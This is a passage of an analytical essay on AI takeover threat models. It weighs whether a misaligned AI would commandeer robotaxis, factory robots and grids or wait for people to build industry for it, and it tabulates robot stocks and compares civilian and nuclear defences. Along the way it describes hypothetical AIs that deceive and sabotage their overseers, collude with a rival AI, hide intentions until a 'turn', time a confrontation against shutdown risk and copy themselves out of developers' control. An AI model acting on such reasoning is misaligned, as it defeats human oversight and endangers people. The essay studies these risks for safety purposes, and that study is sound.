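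The protection people get from being needed also depends on how many of them are needed. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, which gives them considerable collective power if they can organise. She argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Even if Lee is right that people are indispensable, 99% automation could therefore remove most of the protection this gives them.

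## The case that an AI would do better by another route

Many people who take AI takeover seriously doubt that an AI would begin by seizing civilian machines. They expect it to let people build industry for it, to take weapons, or to invent something that makes existing factories unnecessary.

### Industry built with permission

The best-known account of a patient AI is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research until it has Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any person and has its own goals. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins its overseers' trust with profitable products and cures for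 diseases, and the government and the military come to depend on it. It secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and both countries hand over control to a joint system that they believe will keep the peace. The joint system expands manufacturing, and humanity eventually dies out because it is in the way.

A misaligned AI might get factories by asking for them instead of commandeering them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that such an AI would want its own industrial base so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". It would ask for money, government support and factories, and he expects it to get all three. Investors would want a share in a superintelligence, and governments would fear falling behind China. An AI company could afford factories, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025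 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The AI would start in existing car plants with human staff. Later it might get special economic zones, perhaps in a desert, where it could build without the usual regulations.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an AI company would get its car plants by buying them or partnering with their owners. The plants would make humanoids, robots for factories, mining and construction, and machine tools for more factories. At first the company would pay millions of people to do the work under the AI's coaching, a kind of worker he calls a "moist robot".

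Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought treat this AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, about a tenfold gain in total. That may be too high, since the best firms are the best partly because they employ better workers, so the first two gains overlap. But even a threefold gain would be large, and it would need no progress in robotics, so Lee's doubts about robot hands don't apply.

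These workers would follow the AI's instructions because it paid them and they trusted their employer. An AI that had just turned a city's vehicles against their owners would find such workers much harder to recruit.

How long the AI would have to wait is uncertain. AI 2027 allows one year for the industrial transformation. Kokotajlo started from the American mobilisation in the Second World War and guessed that superintelligence would go about five times faster. He argued that human ability can't be close to a natural limit, because the best industrialists are so much faster than ordinary managers. But even the best industrialists have to wait for suppliers and construction. Alexander himself says he is sceptical of the one-year figure.

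In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks converted car plants could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though it could take much longer. In the forum discussion *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo guessed that people alone, in a wartime effort, might increase production about tenfold a year. If that pace held, production would grow from ten thousand robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

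Binder (2026) estimates a slower start in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow by reinvesting its output. Such an economy would double roughly every year, but the first doubling would take several years because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

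### Weapons

Weapons might make a government surrender, which delivery vans can't do. Alexander gives the example of a country that wins every conflict because it has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them against rivals that have none. He thinks true superintelligence would give the same kind of advantage. An AI that wanted obedience quickly would seem to do better with missiles than with vehicles that their owners could recall.

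But the example depends on a monopoly. An AI that captured one country's arsenal would face eight other nuclear powers, some of which could attack its data centres. It would also have to capture the arsenal first. The forum contributor who expects an AI to use humanoids as operators of human machinery thinks nuclear forces are too cautious about hacking to let an AI take charge of them. In that contributor's scenario, the AI first gains control of a government, which it runs from behind a human figurehead, and gets the weapons that way. Agent-5 also gets into the military by invitation. Gaining people's trust therefore seems to be an easier way to get weapons, as well as factories, than seizing them.

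Over several years, an AI could acquire both factories and weapons. Kokotajlo points out that Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred at the start of the war. Binder argues that military power still depends on industry, and that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production. Weapons are a better choice than factories mainly for an AI that needs to coerce people soon.

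### Very small machines

Some researchers expect a superintelligence to skip existing industry. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of molecular nanotechnology, explains that the engineer Eric Drexler first championed the idea of shrinking the methods of mass production until tiny gears, belts and manipulators could assemble materials molecule by molecule.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that living things already show that microscopic, self-replicating factories are possible. Algae are solar-powered, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions. Evolution could improve this machinery only in small steps, each useful in itself, and made it from proteins, whose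 folds depend on weak forces. An engineer could plan ahead and use much stronger materials. Machines like those Drexler described could double every hour using only sunlight and air, so an AI that had them would have little use for car plants, power stations or human workers.

Algae show that very small machines can copy themselves, but not that anyone could quickly design one that builds whatever it is told to. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their site that an early superintelligence might not be able to. Their best guess is that the problem mostly requires thinking and that the testing wouldn't take very long, whereas Lee thought it might take decades. They also say that their book's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology and that its takeover scenario doesn't include it.

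The contributor who wrote the figurehead scenario wanted to show that an AI could take over without nanotechnology. The scenario assumes that neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman intelligence is possible. After gaining control of one country, the AI spends about a year building robots, chip plants and hidden data centres. The contributor admits that the AI is much worse off without nanotechnology, which would be quicker to build and much harder to detect.

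Another participant replied that the AI wouldn't need to hide. Companies would gladly buy and sell the robots, and the robot economy would outgrow the human one until it could push people off their land like a powerful landlord. The exchange is a fair argument that ordinary robots could do the job of nanotechnology. But in both versions, a government or a market lets the AI have the robots.

### An AI with years and an AI with days

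The argument against commandeering is much the same whichever alternative it is compared with. An AI that turns other people's machines against them reveals its hostility at once, yet the owners can still switch the machines off. It also loses the workers, investors and officials whose help would have given it a better route to power. Commandeering would therefore attract only an AI that expected people to shut it down soon or had no better option.

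This applies only to using the machines, because an AI might keep its access to them secret for years. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his takeover scenario as covert preparation followed by open action. Grey and Segerie call the moment of change the "turn", when an AI judges that it has enough power to pursue its real goals despite resistance.

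*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI's choice between cooperating with people and confronting them. The AI receives a reward *r* in every period that it keeps running, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. If it cooperates forever, its expected reward is *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it confronts people, it loses *C* once and can never be shut down, so its expected reward is γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*. With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and confrontation 99*r* − *C*. The AI should therefore confront people unless the loss exceeds about 49 periods of reward.

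The AI in Saklakov's model is too eager to confront people because the model assumes that takeover always succeeds. The model also assumes that conditions never change, so the AI has no reason to wait and chooses only between confronting people now and never doing so. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, that *C* is negligible, and that each period is a month. Suppose also that by waiting three years, while people build industry for it, the AI could raise its chance of success to 90%. If the risk of shutdown is 1% a month, the AI should act now only if its present chance of success is above about 70%. The threshold falls to about 11% at a monthly risk of 10%, and to 2% at 50%. These inputs are invented, but the threshold drops so steeply that the AI's expectation of being shut down matters more than almost anything else.

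An AI with years to wait therefore has little reason to commandeer anything early. But waiting has dangers besides shutdown. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or its developers might abandon it for another model. The AI would have to weigh how fast its goals were drifting against how fast its chances of takeover were improving. The post also suggests that the first AI capable of takeover might still be worse than people at many mental tasks, and might act before it was ready. One reader thought AIs were unlikely to have goals fixed enough for them to worry about changes to them. Another said that an AI weaker than the rest of the world would probably consider less risky ways of getting what it wanted before attempting takeover.

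Agent-4 deals with the danger of replacement by designing its own successor. In AI 2027's second ending, though, the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers isolate Agent-4, confirm that it has been sabotaging their work, and shut it down. Kokotajlo said he and his colleagues produced this ending by looking for the smallest change that could plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome, so it isn't a forecast. Still, changing two votes is enough to defeat the patient AI in this scenario.

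Waiting becomes riskier for a misaligned AI the longer the industry takes to build. An AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown each month has an 89% chance of surviving for a year, but only a 16% chance of surviving for fifteen years. If Lee is right that mass-producing capable robots will take 10 to 20 years, a misaligned AI has more reason to act early than it would on Kokotajlo's timetable, although an early attempt would also be much less likely to succeed.

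An AI with only days left has almost nothing to lose, so even a very small chance would be worth taking. But it would have to use the machines as they are. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that robot production would lag even if capabilities jumped overnight. In a few days an AI might stop or steer machines, but it could hardly retask a factory, and controlling a fleet of vans would not keep its data centre running. Copying itself to computers outside its developers' control would deal with the threat more directly. Commandeering machines might cause enough confusion to give it more time, or give it something to bargain with, but both fall far short of takeover.

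### When the routes combine

Like Shulman's patient AI, the one in AI 2027 eventually commandeers machines, using the factories and robots against the people who paid for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI could act against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The disagreement is therefore largely about which machines an AI would commandeer and when.

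If the AI waited, it would have much better machines to take. The plants would already be set up to make robots, so the AI wouldn't have to retask them. It might have designed the robots itself, including the controls for switching them off. The new industry might not look threatening either. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that machines making more machines "doesn't mean hordes of robots building more robots". If so, much of the AI's industrial base could look like ordinary factories with fewer staff.

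Today's machines would still be useful to an AI that could wait, because it could use them to build more. Davidson and Hadshar think that moving them into robot production would make the first doublings faster. In Binder's model, the start is slow partly because such equipment is scarce. But an AI using the machines this way would need several years of human help, so their usefulness here doesn't show that the existing stock would give it enough power for a takeover.

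During those years people could refuse to continue the build-up. Kokotajlo thinks international regulation could slow it, though he doesn't expect that to happen. Binder doubts that anyone could stop it entirely, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that banned them. But that kind of competition puts much less pressure on governments to give up the ability to shut the factories down, since keeping an unused off switch barely reduces output.

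## How many machines there are and how fast the stock is growing

An AI that attempted a takeover soon would depend on the machines that already exist, but nobody counts all civilian automation together. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the fullest figures. In its latest, from September 2026, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* covers factory robots and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers robots in other workplaces and homes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* that IFR doesn't class drones or driverless cars as robots.

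Epoch AI has estimated how many drones and other robots manufacturers made in 2025. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the size of Waymo's fleet. The fleet size for the Chinese operator Pony AI comes from the company's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and the one for its rival WeRide comes from Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). The Robot Report (2026) covers Amazon's warehouses.

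| Class | Number | Measure | Growth | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In use | 9% a year | 2025 | IFR |
| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 | Installed in the year | 11% a year | 2025 | IFR |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | Made in the year | Doubling in about 8 years | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Shipped in the year | 24% a year | 2025 | IFR |
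| Transport and logistics robots (part of the row above) | 117,500 | Sold in the year | 21% a year | 2025 | IFR |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | 1 million | Deployed so far | – | 2025 | The Robot Report |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | Made in the year | Doubling in about 3.5 years | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Drones | 16 million | Made in the year | Doubling in about 2.7 years | 2025 | Epoch AI |
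| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | Made in the year | Doubling in 10 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | Made in the year | Doubling in 6 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Waymo's driverless cars | About 4,000 | In the fleet | – | October 2026 | DiMauro |
| Pony AI's driverless taxis | 2,768 | In the fleet | – | September 2026 | Pony AI |
| WeRide's vehicles | Over 1,800 | In the fleet | – | July 2026 | Huxiu |

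This section leaves out automated factories and grid control systems because a count of them would mean little. One grid control system can cover a whole region, and two factories may have almost nothing in common.

### Factory robots

The figure of 5 million industrial robots is an estimate. Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025* that only Japan's robot association reports an actual stock. For every other country, IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years, assuming that owners scrap each robot at 12 years old. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average working life was closer to 15 years, which would make the true stock larger. But cheap robots may last less than five years, and factories have been buying more of them.

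Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by about 400,000, or 9%. The other 200,000 or so replaced robots that IFR assumes had worn out. An AI that took over the existing stock and could not make more robots would lose roughly that many each year, and more later on, because factories have bought far more robots in recent years than they did 12 years ago.

IFR counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is reprogrammable, meaning that its motions can be changed without altering the hardware, and multipurpose, meaning that it can be adapted to a different application with physical alterations. By this definition, software can steer an industrial robot, but retasking it takes hardware work.

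This definition excludes much factory automation. Müller's examples are loaders built into machine tools, circuit-board assembly equipment, and automated storage systems, each of which does only one job. The 5 million figure therefore understates how much factory machinery is computer-controlled, although most of the excluded machines are even harder to retask than the arms.

Epoch AI's estimate of 570,000 arms for 2025 is at least 30,000 lower than IFR's count of installations. Most of the gap is probably due to timing. Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, five months before IFR had results for the year. Until then, IFR's forecast was 575,000, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, and factories bought more than IFR expected. The two organisations also measure slightly different things. Epoch AI estimates production, while IFR tries to count robots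 installed at the customer's site but accepts shipment figures where suppliers have nothing better. They could therefore assign different years to a robot that leaves its maker in December and spends months with the engineers who build its work cell.

Chinese factories installed 354,000 of these robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before. IFR's *Press Releases* put China's stock at about 2 million in 2024, over two-fifths of the world's total and 4.5 times the stock of Japan, which has the second largest. American factories installed almost 38,500 in 2025, about 6% of the world total. An AI that American companies put in charge of their plants would therefore control only a small share of the world's robot arms. To control most of them, it would also have to reach Chinese factories, perhaps through a deal with a Chinese AI like the one in AI 2027.

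The breakdown by industry is more favourable to an AI that wants to build robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives 96,400 new robots for China's electronics industry, 78,900 for its car industry and 78,700 for metal and machinery. These industries accounted for 72% of the country's new robots, and they already make motors, circuit boards and precision metal parts.

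Even in manufacturing, people far outnumber robots. IFR reports 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in Western Europe in 2024, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. There are therefore about 37 people per robot in Western Europe and 76 in Asia. This ratio gives some idea of how many people an AI would still need if it took over every robot in these factories, although it doesn't measure how much of the work each group does, since one welding robot can replace several welders.

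### Robots in warehouses, in homes and in the air

The figures for service robots are less reliable. IFR bases them on a sample of 238 suppliers, doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, and strongly advises against comparing one year's report with another's. The true total is presumably higher than the almost 250,000 professional robots in the table.

The sample could miss robots like Amazon's. Amazon deployed its one millionth robot in 2025, at a warehouse in Japan. That is more than eight times the number of transport and logistics robots IFR counted worldwide that year. Part of the gap is because Amazon built up its fleet over many years, but part may be because it develops robots for its own use, which a survey of sales might not include. A million robots across just over 300 sites would average about 3,000 per site, though the million may include robots Amazon has since retired.

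Amazon's fleet also has a single owner. Its million robots follow one company's software, so an AI would probably find them easier to take over than the 5 million industrial robots, which belong to many factories with different equipment. But shelf-carrying robots are only useful in a warehouse.

IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37%, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 33 million wheeled household robots. Most consumer robots are vacuum cleaners, though robotic lawnmowers are growing much faster, at over 300% a year.

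Epoch AI's figure of 16 million drones includes military drones. The war in Ukraine has driven much of the recent growth, and production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, has passed 2 million a year. Military drones are not part of the civilian stock that an AI could commandeer, and an army that uses them as weapons expects to lose them quickly.

The estimates for humanoids vary more than the others. *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), from the market research firm Interact Analysis, puts production at more than 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 16,000, and IFR counts about 7,000. IFR's figure is the lowest partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres that companies sold for commercial and professional work. Interact Analysis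 estimates that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, which would be perhaps 2,000 machines, went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. The rest went to researchers, entertainment and projects collecting training data.

Chinese companies made over 90% of them. Two firms, Unitree and Agibot, together made more than half.

### Driverless vehicles

Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide have about 8,600 vehicles between them. At the rate of 60 million cars a year that Shulman used, the world's car plants make that many in about an hour and a quarter, so the supply of cars is clearly not limiting the size of these fleets.

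Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest operator in China, is harder to measure because Baidu did not disclose its fleet size with its latest results (Huxiu, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*, 2026). Yang's *百度Q3财报* (DoNews, 2026) reports that Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres without a driver at the controls in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone during the same period. Based on these distances, Apollo Go's fleet is probably no bigger than Waymo's, unless its cars spend far more time parked.

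Growth has been quick but uneven. Pony AI had 1,975 driverless taxis when it announced its second-quarter results in August (Pony AI, 2026), and 40% more by the end of September. It has also begun mass-producing driverless trucks but doesn't say how many. Apollo Go had to suspend its service in Wuhan after many of its cars stopped unexpectedly in late March. Huxiu reports that Apollo Go was still running road tests there in November to prepare for a phased return. Chinese regulators told the whole industry to inspect itself, and several companies slowed their expansion. Since one large failure held back competitors too, a visible attempt to commandeer a fleet would probably also slow the growth of the stock.

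### Two doubling times

Growth rates differ widely between industrial robots and Waymo's cars. At 9% a year, the stock of industrial robots would roughly double in eight years (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99), from 5 million today to 10 million around 2033. It has recently grown slightly faster than that, more than doubling in seven years according to IFR.

Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly using $5 billion that it borrowed in October 2026. To grow fivefold in about 14 months, the fleet would have to double every six months.

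The Waymo figure is what the company plans, whereas the industrial robot figure counts purchases that factories have already made. Demand for Waymo's rides may not keep up. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses state regulator data to show that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that a pause in motorway driving had left them badly distributed. September was still Waymo's busiest month in the state, with over 1.5 million rides.

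A hijacker wouldn't care whether a car had paying passengers, so the size of the fleet matters more here than the number of rides. But the company pays for every car, so a fleet that drives around half empty is harder to expand fivefold. More cars also need more human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, and at that rate five times as much driving would mean about five times as many requests for help.

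### Why the smallest classes grow fastest

Epoch AI estimates that humanoids double every six months and arms every eight years, but the number of arms is still growing by far more in absolute terms. Doubling every six months means quadrupling in a year, so humanoid production would have risen by about 12,000 between 2024 and 2025. The stock of industrial robots grew by about 400,000 in the same year, even after subtracting those that IFR assumes had worn out.

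Small classes can grow quickly because a single new customer or production line makes a large difference to them. Epoch AI notes that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Early buyers of humanoids also tend to want them for research or publicity, so sales can be strong before the robots do much useful work. Once those buyers have enough, further growth will depend on customers who expect the robots to pay for themselves. For these reasons, Epoch AI calls the current humanoid trend anomalous. It trusts the quadruped trend more because companies already use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

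Industrial robot arms had their early growth decades ago. Manufacturers were already making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, and many of today's sales replace old machines. Growth can still pick up again after a long plateau, as it did in the 2010s when China's industrial expansion set off a new wave of buying.

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would overtake the production of robot arms in 2028. Interact Analysis expects much slower growth, with shipments for real-world use exceeding 700,000 a year by 2035 and large-scale commercial use not taking off until after 2032. Growing from about 2,000 a year to 700,000 in ten years would still mean doubling every 14 months, but at that rate humanoids would remain a small part of the stock for the rest of the 2020s.

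### When one vacuum cleaner counts as much as one welding arm

Epoch AI's estimates add up to almost 50 million robots made in 2025. About 99% of them were wheeled robots or drones. The total may make these robots sound much more useful to an AI than they are, because it includes 33 million machines that mostly clean floors.

By a rough estimate, the industrial arms made in 2025 weigh nearly twice as much in total as the wheeled robots, even though there were 58 wheeled robots for every arm. Assuming a robot vacuum cleaner weighs 4 kilograms, a humanoid 50 and an industrial arm 400, the arms would total about 230,000 tonnes, the wheeled robots 130,000 and the humanoids 800. These weights are round guesses, and industrial arms in particular come in many sizes.

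Weight isn't a good measure of usefulness either. By weight, an arm that can only reach the inside of its own cell counts for more than a lighter robot that can walk to wherever there is work. A driverless car weighs more than either and can't pick anything up. A machine's usefulness to an AI depends on its strength, movement and skill, and on whether it is in the right place, so no single total can measure how much physical power the stock represents.

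Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warn about millions of hijacked robots. Millions of robots already exist, but they are mostly vacuum cleaners, factory arms, and machines that carry things around warehouses. The general-purpose robots that most worry the RAND team number in the tens of thousands.

### Plans and forecasts

The plans and forecasts differ even more than the current growth rates. The table shows how quickly each class would have to double to meet them.

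| Class | Now | Later | Doubling time needed | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed per year | About 600,000 in 2025 | 806,000 in 2029 | About 9 years | Trade body's forecast | IFR |
| Waymo's fleet | About 4,000 in October 2026 | 20,000 at the end of 2027 | About 6 months | Company's plan | DiMauro |
| Pony AI's fleet | 2,768 in September 2026 | 3,500 at the end of 2026 | About 9 months | Company's target | Pony AI |
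| Humanoids shipped per year for real-world use | About 2,000 in 2025 | 700,000 in 2035 | About 14 months | Market forecast | Interact Analysis |

Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach 1 million by 2035, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). If China has 10,000 robotaxis now, which is a guess, the fleet would have to double about every 16 months for nine years to reach 1 million.

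Epoch AI also extends its trends to 2031 and gets about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These appear to be running totals, because at Epoch AI's doubling times drone production would reach only about 73 million a year by then. Epoch AI considers the humanoid total much more speculative than the others, which it finds plausible if current trials of surveillance, delivery and logistics robots succeed.

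An AI that attempted a takeover at the end of 2027 would find about 6 million industrial robots if their growth continued, and 20,000 Waymo cars if the company's plan succeeded. Epoch AI expects humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by then if growth slows somewhat from its current pace, so manufacturers would have made fewer than 300,000 in total. The AI would therefore have to rely mainly on robot arms already in factories today.

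A later attempt could have far more robots to commandeer, especially if they became useful enough for everyone to want them. If that happened at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main limits would be factory construction and the supply of precision gearboxes. Even 10 million is a hundredth of the billion a year that Shulman thought a converted car industry could make. The estimates differ partly because Shulman assumed superintelligent AI would direct the work, while Epoch AI assumes ordinary engineers and managers would.

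## Whether civilian machines are less well defended than weapons

The argument for commandeering assumes that companies guard their machines less well than armed forces guard weapons. One way to test this is to compare a robotaxi fleet, a car factory and a grid control room with a nuclear missile force. But armed forces guard nuclear missiles much more carefully than trucks and small drones, so a civilian machine could be easier to take than a missile and still as hard to take as some weapons.

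Four layers of defence matter. Network separation keeps outside computers from reaching a machine, and authorisation requires a person to approve the machine's actions. Physical guarding keeps intruders away from it. Recovery is the owner's ability to regain control after losing it. The civilian entries in the table describe only typical protections, because companies have much more freedom than a missile force in how they protect their machines.

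| Layer | Missile force | Robotaxi fleet | Car factory | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Mostly dedicated military systems | Little, since the cars need a phone connection | Varies by owner | Often separate from office computers, but connected across a region |
| Authorisation by people | President's order, which several people carry out | Software assigns trips, people help when needed | Engineers change programmes, software sets the schedule | People approve some actions, others are automatic |
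| Physical guarding | Armed troops | None on the road | Fences, locks and staff | Locked control room, many unstaffed substations |
| Recovering control | Immediate, by force if necessary, but impossible after launch | Quick to stop, slow to restore | Quick to stop, slow to restore | Partly by hand, slow to restore fully |

### Network separation

American nuclear forces rely on many systems, rather than a single sealed network, to carry warnings and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 such systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The law requires the military to assess every year how well they would withstand a cyberattack. But officials have discussed integrating these systems with those that command conventional forces, and want to use commercial technology for some improvements, so nuclear systems may become less separate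 from others.

The rules on digital threats have also changed recently. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires protection against unauthorised access "by physical or digital means" and formal certification of the software and staff. An official says in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960.

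A robotaxi operator can't isolate its cars from the outside world to the same degree, because it has to reach them over the public phone network, including to send over-the-air software updates. Visiting thousands of cars one at a time would be slow and expensive, so a central system manages all of them. Somebody who took over that system might control the whole fleet.

Ordinary vehicles increasingly have remote links too. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had access to its battery and power controls over the mobile network, so it could in theory stop the bus or put it out of action. Ruter did not report that Yutong could steer it. The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL, could not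 receive over-the-air updates.

Yutong disputes the finding and calls remote control technically impossible. It says that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval and that the updates don't affect the vehicle's controls (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). But this mostly describes how Yutong uses the link, while Ruter was testing what the link would allow. Fortune (2025) reports that Yutong had the access for ordinary software updates and diagnostics. The RSIS commentary *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) extends the concern to any vehicle that exchanges signals with outside systems.

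Factories and grids are harder to generalise about. Many plants separate the network that runs the machines from the office network, but planning software and remote maintenance both need a connection between the two. North American standards require utilities to protect their most important control systems, while American car factories have no equivalent rule. In *OT cyber policy*, Messieh (2024) criticises US policy on the security of physical systems for focusing on specific events instead of the problem as a whole.

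AI is also getting much better at breaking into company networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled and no human help, compromised a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run.

The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no real users, and accidentally gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The faster model's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real company's staff more than half a day to notice the intrusion. Because the simulated company did research and had no production line, the test can't show whether factory workers would see a machine behaving oddly and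 switch it off, or whether an intruder could get the line to make anything useful.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This test is closer to a factory, but it is still a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests of two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. One of the models succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges but solved none in the hardest class.

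Robotaxis are clearly less isolated from outside networks than a missile force is, and the same is probably true of most factories. The gap is likely to be smaller for a well-run grid control room, but measuring it would require tests at real sites.

### Authorisation by people

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president confirms the order with personal codes, and the military then carries it out. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, coded locks prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

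The weapon itself contains further barriers. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, one switch opens only for a unique signal, which the weapon cannot store and a person must enter. A wrong signal locks the switch in the safe position. The Department also requires the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, but that figure concerns accidents and doesn't measure how well the weapon would resist a determined intruder.

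The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two screened people, each able to spot the other's mistakes, to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) finds this rule throughout the chain of command in nuclear-armed states. Even a leader with sole legal authority to order a launch usually can't carry it out alone.

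These safeguards confirm that an order is genuine, but not that the leader had good reason to give it. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president, who by some estimates would have less than ten minutes to decide during a missile attack. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. Its warning system now compares sensors that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, but misleading a person who has only minutes to decide is still easier than breaking a coded lock.

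Companies buy civilian automation largely so that machines can act without human approval. A robotaxi company's remote staff step in when a car needs help, but the car doesn't need their permission to drive. In a car factory, engineers approve changes to a robot's programme, and the robot can then run the new programme thousands of times without further approval. Grid control rooms combine approval in advance with intervention when needed.

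Weapons and civilian machines are defended differently because their owners want different things. Nuclear weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and must never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. A factory owner cares mostly that the machines always work, because a stopped production line costs money.

Civilian machines are furthest behind missiles in requiring people to carry out orders, and the gap will grow if owners put AI in charge of their plants. By contrast, Congress declared in a 2024 law that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a nuclear order.

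### Physical guarding

Troops guard American nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense tests the defences with mock attacks. The troops must detect intruders as far from the weapon as possible, slow them down and defeat them. A car factory has fences, locks and perhaps some guards, who would call the police if someone broke in. A robotaxi has no guard and lets strangers in many times a day.

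Weak guarding does little to help an AI that enters through a network, because guards stop people and vehicles. It also makes it easier for owners to take their machines back. An electrician can walk into a car plant and cut its power, and a parked lorry can block a robotaxi. By contrast, an AI that had won the obedience of a missile base's troops would have walls and weapons to keep out anyone trying to retake the base.

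Civilian machines have much weaker physical protection than missiles. But an AI would have to defend the machines it seized, and at first it would have few robots that could guard them.

### Recovering control

If intruders get hold of a US nuclear weapon, US forces must "take any and all actions necessary" to regain control of it immediately. They can do this only before launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

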